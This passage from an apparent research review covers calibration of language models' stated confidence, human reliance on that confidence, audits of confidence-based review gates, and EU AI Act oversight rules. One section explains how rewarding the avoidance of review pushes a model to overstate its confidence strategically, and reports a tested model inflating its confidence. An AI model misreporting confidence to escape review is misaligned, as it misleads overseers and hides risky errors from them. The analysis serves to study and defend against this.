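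One difference between the two studies is what they measured. The probability of an answer token copied from the reasoning can stay near 1 while the model's stated confidence falls. This doesn't fully explain why the results differ, because Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also measured stated confidence and found no improvement from RLVR. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterward, it was right 63% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by stating 100% confidence every time.

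The models' reasoning may matter more. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested had learned from long examples in which a model checks its own work. On science questions, they stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, and those answers were also less often correct. Difficulties that arise during reasoning give a model a basis for stating lower confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the model's average confidence on competition math rose from about 88% to more than 98%. But no one has tested this explanation by varying only the type of reasoning.

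### Repairs for preference training

Leng and colleagues designed two repairs for reward models that favor high confidence. PPO-M, which produced the replacement reward model in their controlled test, fine-tunes an existing one on responses with a high rating $h$ or a low rating $l$ attached. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to the prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr)$$

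The first term is small when the reward model scores the chosen response higher with a high rating than with a low one, and the second term is small when it scores the rejected response higher with a low rating than with a high one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. Software removes the confidence rating from the response, gets a score $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and compares it with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. The reward is then

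$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and $w$ is 2. Suppose the running average is 1.0 and a response scores 1.5. With a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is $1.5 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.9$, and with 30% it is 1.3. For a response that scores 0.5, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.7, so low confidence now pays better.

PPO-C still doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Its formula is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model maximizes its reward by stating 100% when the expected score is even slightly above average and 0% when it is slightly below. PPO-M has a similar weakness because it trains the reward model only to distinguish high ratings from low ones. Both methods also use the reward model's preferences as a proxy for truth.

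The results were modest. For Llama 3 8B answering directly, average ECE over the six test sets was 0.41 after ordinary PPO, 0.37 after PPO-M and 0.33 after PPO-C, while average AUROC barely changed, at 0.55, 0.56 and 0.54 respectively. For Mistral-7B, PPO-M lowered ECE from 0.40 to 0.33, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52. The training prompts came from a general collection rather than from the test sets, so the test tasks were fairly unfamiliar to the models. Neither method noticeably harmed Llama's performance in conversation.

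*Calibration-aware fine-tuning* instead corrects a finished model's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already undergone DPO or RLHF. Training used 3,000 multiple-choice questions and the ordinary supervised loss on the answer letter. ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. On science questions from a benchmark outside the training data, it fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069.

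Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary loss, as expected from the explanation of why GPT-4 became less calibrated. Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, did slightly better on the unfamiliar questions for two of the four models. The experiment concerned token probabilities and did not measure AUROC.

### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

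Damani and colleagues changed the reward in RLVR so that it depends on the number the model states. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which equals $(q-p)^2 + p - p^2$. Subtracting it from $p$, the average of $z$, leaves an expected reward of

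$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $p$, and that highest value is $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40.

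The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, an honest 70% answer would lose 0.21 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would reintroduce this problem even with the correctness term. An honest 50% answer would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

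The table compares the new reward with ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B. The unfamiliar tasks include trivia and science, as well as mathematics for the model trained on reading questions.

| Trained on | Reward | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
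| | With Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | With Brier penalty | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The penalty improved both calibration and discrimination, and accuracy on the training subjects was less than a point lower than with ordinary RLVR. But on unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence still differed from its success rate by 21 to 25 points on average.

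Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the reading questions. This may also have made it unusually easy for the model to learn when to lower its confidence, because it could do so when evidence was missing.

A separate classifier may be better for deciding which answers to escalate to humans. On mathematics, a classifier trained to judge the RLVR model's answers had the same ECE as the model trained with the Brier penalty but a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). However, its AUROC was only 0.55 on unfamiliar tasks, and using it requires running two large models. Prompting the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty, without retraining it, helped much less, lowering ECE on the reading questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

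### Training agents on eventual success

Hathidara applied the same kind of penalty to agents that take many steps. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states its chance of completing the task. When the attempt ends, training scores all the stated chances against the final result. An action can be sensible even if the attempt fails, so these numbers don't measure how likely the current step is to be right.

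In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Training with each of four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts have more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

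The better evidence comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of these steps, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

Agents learned to recognize hard tasks more easily than failing attempts, according to a comparison of successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training did not clearly improve early discrimination between the two kinds of attempt in ALFWorld, but improved it by 0.07 in a second simulation, TextWorld. An agent's confidence could therefore help a company decide which tasks to give to people at the start, but it is weaker evidence for interrupting an attempt that is going wrong.

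Separate training on recorded attempts gave larger gains that are harder to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 in three simulations, but a formula using only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86. In all these experiments, the agents were trained and tested in the same simulation, so the results cover only new tasks of a familiar kind.

### When avoiding review earns a reward

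These rewards encourage a model to state accurate confidence only if nothing else depends on the confidence it states. A developer who wants fewer unnecessary reviews might also penalize each escalation. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) points out that training then rewards the stated confidence both for its accuracy and for the action it authorizes.

Suppose the model receives Damani and colleagues' reward plus a bonus $b$ whenever its stated confidence reaches the gate's threshold $\tau$. If its true chance of being right is below the threshold, stating $\tau$ instead of $p$ costs $(\tau-p)^2$ and gains $b$. Overstating therefore pays whenever

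$$p > \tau - \sqrt{b}$$

With a threshold of 90% and a bonus of only 0.04, the model does best by stating 90% for every answer that has a 70% to 90% chance of being right. The gate then accepts all of these answers, and the stated confidence can't be used to tell which ones are riskier. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes this incentive for proper scoring rules in general and derives a formula for the size of the inflation.

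*The Confidence Game* (2026) models the problem as a repeated game in which a user decides whether to delegate to an agent that reports its confidence. The agent's reputation gives it some reason to be accurate, but the paper proves that honest reporting is still not an equilibrium, since an honest agent could do better by misreporting. The language model tested in this role greatly inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. The paper suggests that this was partly a misjudgment, because the model underestimated how willing the user already was to delegate.

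One response is to adjust the threshold, since the distortion is predictable. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* shows that the right threshold can select the same cases as truthful reports would. In the example, a company that wants to accept only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right could set the threshold at 95%. If it wanted at least a 90% chance, it would need a threshold of 110%, but confidence can't exceed 100%. The method also assumes that the model has learned exactly the best strategy. If training stopped short of that, the model would inflate its confidence in some answers but not others.

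### Scoring confidence separately

Developers can address this more directly by keeping the gate's outcome out of the reward for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues' method makes this possible, although they designed it to protect accuracy, not to prevent strategic reporting. The model reasons and answers, then states its confidence. The method rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration. A developer who added a bonus for avoiding review could keep it away from the confidence tokens in the same way.

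On five sets of competition-style math problems, the method cut the average ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR and was 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' combined reward. The proof that the combined reward favors the best answer applies only to the best possible result of training. Ma and colleagues show that accuracy and calibration can conflict while an overconfident model is being trained. Hard problems may worsen this conflict, because under the combined reward a right answer earns only $2q$ more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence $q$. At 10% confidence, the difference is 0.2 points instead of the usual one point.

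Ma and colleagues also made the calibration reward less noisy by using the share of correct answers in each group of attempts at a problem. If the model solves a problem in three of eight attempts, this part of the reward moves its confidence towards 37.5% in all eight. That helps the model recognize hard problems, which is most of what a gate needs when every case is different. It doesn't help the model tell correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem, so the method combines it with each attempt's own result.

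Separate scoring doesn't fully remove the incentive, because stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it. If a bonus for avoiding review also rewards the reasoning, training could favor reasoning that sounds certain, which might raise the stated confidence. The swapped reasoning that Yaldiz and colleagues tested had this effect on token probabilities. A safer design leaves the cost of reviews out of training and uses it only to set the gate's threshold.

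The calibration reward also depends on knowing which answers were right, which is hard to determine for accepted answers after deployment. If the developer counts an answer as right because nobody complained, the reward will encourage high confidence. The hand-checked sample that a company needs to estimate its gate's errors could also provide reliable outcomes for training.

Pressure toward overconfidence can also come from outside training. If a company picks whichever version of a model escalates the fewest cases, it will tend to pick one that overstates its confidence, even if every version was trained with a sound reward.

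## What people do with a model's confidence

A gate reduces errors only if the person who receives an escalated case decides it better than the model would have. That depends partly on how the person interprets the model's confidence, which they may see as a number, read in the model's wording, or infer only from the fact that the gate escalated the case.

### Certain, plain and doubtful answers

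Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to see how people act on a model's wording. Participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's". The reply stopped before the answer, so participants had only the wording to judge by when they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Each of the 25 participants made 106 of these choices.

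Participants relied on openings that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and they relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The real chat models in the study nearly always gave plain answers unless a prompt asked for more, so readers would probably have taken most of those answers as confident. A model can therefore come to sound sure because raters dislike doubt, even if it never learns to write "I'm certain".

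Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and got feedback after each round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When Marvin's wording always matched the truth, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. These participants made the right choice in 76% of those rounds. Anyone who followed the wording would have scored 75%, so the low score mostly reflects the experiment's design. In the last 30 rounds, which matter more, Marvin's wording was accurate again, but the group scored only 86%. A group that had seen five right answers worded with doubt recovered to 98%.

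Misplaced certainty may have done more lasting damage because it made participants lose a point, while misplaced doubt only made them miss a chance to earn one. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

### Long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence with people's belief in its answers. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers. For each one, they read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC when the models explained their answers in their usual way.

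| Model and questions | Model's token probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The explanations gave people little of the information in the token probabilities about which answers were right. People also believed the answers too readily, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The gap in AUROC may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of token probabilities.

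In a second experiment, researchers varied the length of the model's explanations and their wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase expressing certainty or doubt.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only people's estimates for answers where the model's wording matched the token probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer. These estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, so it doesn't show how people would react to a model whose wording always matched.

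Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person has another way to find the right one. A company therefore gains little by escalating cases to people who know no more than the model and have no time to investigate.

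### Learning to discount an overconfident model

People can learn to correct for overconfidence with enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly named the more common color in a cloud of moving dots. The colors were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

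In the overconfident version, the AI typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a well-centered AI (86%). They had learned that when this AI stated 60% confidence, it was probably wrong. Platt scaling makes the same kind of correction with a formula.

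The effects of overconfidence lasted in the trivia game, where Marvin's certain wrong answers were worded like its certain right ones, so participants had no way to tell them apart. The dot AI's confidence was too high, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Experience can teach people to rescale a model's confidence, but it can't make that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

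When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants did not learn the pattern. Some real models have shown a weaker version of this reversal, including Gemini 3.1 Pro when it matched texts to their writers.

Reviewers of escalated decisions rarely get such clear and immediate feedback. They may never learn whether their decisions were right, and they don't see the high-confidence cases.

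### How escalation affects the reviewer

Showing a reviewer the model's confidence doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty. Accuracy was 66% without the bar and 62% with it, and agreement with the model was 67% without the bar and 66% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The bar made people slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25 without it).

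Other displays changed behavior more. Shading each word by its token probability raised agreement with the model to 73%, without improving accuracy. When each step of the argument had its own percentage, people clicked a link to check the answer on 32% of questions, down from 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found this display clear enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

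High stated confidence from a model can also make reviewers more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their own confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

A model's answer can influence people's judgments separately from its stated confidence. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles alone and then again after seeing GPT's label. When GPT's label was wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. People generally became more confident after seeing GPT's labels.

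Hiding the answer avoids this problem but may create another. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Software scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which need different treatments. Some clinicians saw every score. For others, the software replaced its wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions whose scores it replaced.

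| What the clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The software's score, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring to the clinicians removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had scores. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so the study tests how people respond to escalation rather than how well a confidence gate works. It suggests that tests of gates can overestimate their benefit when they assume that people decide escalated cases as well as they would without AI.

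The mix of escalated cases also affects how accurately people judge them. A gate can escalate mostly one kind of case, especially if the model had few examples of that kind in training. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 escalated images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Accuracy also fell when most images were non-smooth.

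Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt a long run of identical ones. In the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. Telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven could help, but the researchers did not test this.

### Auditing the accepted cases

Because reviewers never see the accepted cases, the company has to check a random sample of them to estimate the gate's true error rate.

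Suppose the gate from the first section now handles 10,000 decisions a month. It accepts 8,500, all with a stated confidence of 95%. If that figure were accurate, about 425 of them would be wrong. The company has people check 200 accepted decisions at random, and they find 31 errors, or 15.5%. If $\hat R$ is the error rate in the sample and $n$ is the number of decisions checked, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

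$$\hat R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}} = 0.155 \pm 0.050$$

The true error rate is therefore probably between 10.5% and 20.5%, or about 890 to 1,740 errors a month. The audit adds only 13% to the 1,500 reviews the company already does, but it is enough to show that the stated 95% is far too high.

Checking 800 decisions would halve the margin of error to 2.5 points. Showing that a gate is very safe takes more work than showing that it is unsafe. The company would have to check about 300 accepted decisions and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong.

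The sample has to be random. Complaints are a poor substitute because nobody complains when the company wrongly pays an expense claim. Auditors should also decide each case before they see the model's answer. If they overlooked a quarter of the errors because the model's answer seemed reasonable, they would find about 23 instead of 31, and the estimate would fall to 11.5%.

A company could also add the audited cases, unmarked, to the reviewers' ordinary queue. Reviewers could then no longer assume that the gate had escalated every case they saw, and the mix of cases might be less lopsided. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement.

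### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, override or stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

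These duties do not apply yet. Amendments adopted in July moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most systems already on the market by these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030.

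Article 14 neither approves nor forbids using a model's confidence to choose which cases people review. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) don't settle the question, because they cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidelines on the requirements are to follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the drafts, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, so a company could not avoid the rules by sending some cases to people for review.

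A gate may be compatible with Article 14, which requires effective oversight of the system rather than a human check of every output. But overseers who see only escalated cases would have trouble noticing unexpected behavior in accepted ones. Random audits would make the gate easier to defend.

The Act goes further for one use, identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This rule applies regardless of the system's confidence, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

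### Review by stakes

The rule for remote identification is an example of review by stakes, in which people check every decision that could do serious harm, whatever confidence the model states. A company could do the same for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as making large payments or deleting customer records.

Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 monthly decisions concern large expense claims, where an error costs \$4,000. An error on any other claim costs \$100. The model gets 20% of both kinds of claim wrong, and the gate catches 35% of the errors on each kind. Each review takes six minutes, and reviewers are always right.

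| Which claims people review | Reviews | Hours | Errors caught | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those below 90% confidence | 1,500 | 150 | 700 | \$206,500 |
| All large claims | 500 | 50 | 100 | \$400,000 |
| All large claims, and small ones below 90% | 1,925 | 193 | 765 | \$466,500 |

Reviewing all the large claims catches far fewer errors but prevents almost twice the losses in a third of the time. The cost-based threshold leads to the same policy. If a review costs \$10, the model should act alone on a small claim only if its confidence is at least 90%, and on a large one only if it is at least 99.75%. A company would need a huge number of past cases to know whether a stated 99.75% was accurate, so it may as well review every large claim.

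The advantage disappears if errors do about the same harm in every case, because stakes then don't help in choosing which cases to review. The review workload also grows quickly when many decisions are important. If half the claims were large, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a month. In Liu and Du's test of a sales assistant, the fixed pricing rules sent more than twice as many decisions to people as the confidence gate did.

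A strict confidence gate can also create a lot of work for reviewers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means setting aside more than half of the right answers, even though the confidence signal is well calibrated. People would have to review over 60% of all cases. Where even a 5% error rate is too high, they could review every case in less than two thirds more time.

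Review by stakes also depends on reviewers staying alert. A confidence gate that can tell right answers from wrong ones fills the queue with likely errors, whereas most of the decisions in a stakes-based queue may be right. Pesenti and colleagues cite research on airport screening and mammography in which people more often missed what they were looking for when it was rare. Their own galaxy experiment did not show this effect, but a reviewer who approves 50 large payments in a row may well miss the error in the next one. The company can measure this by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, though this takes more of their time.
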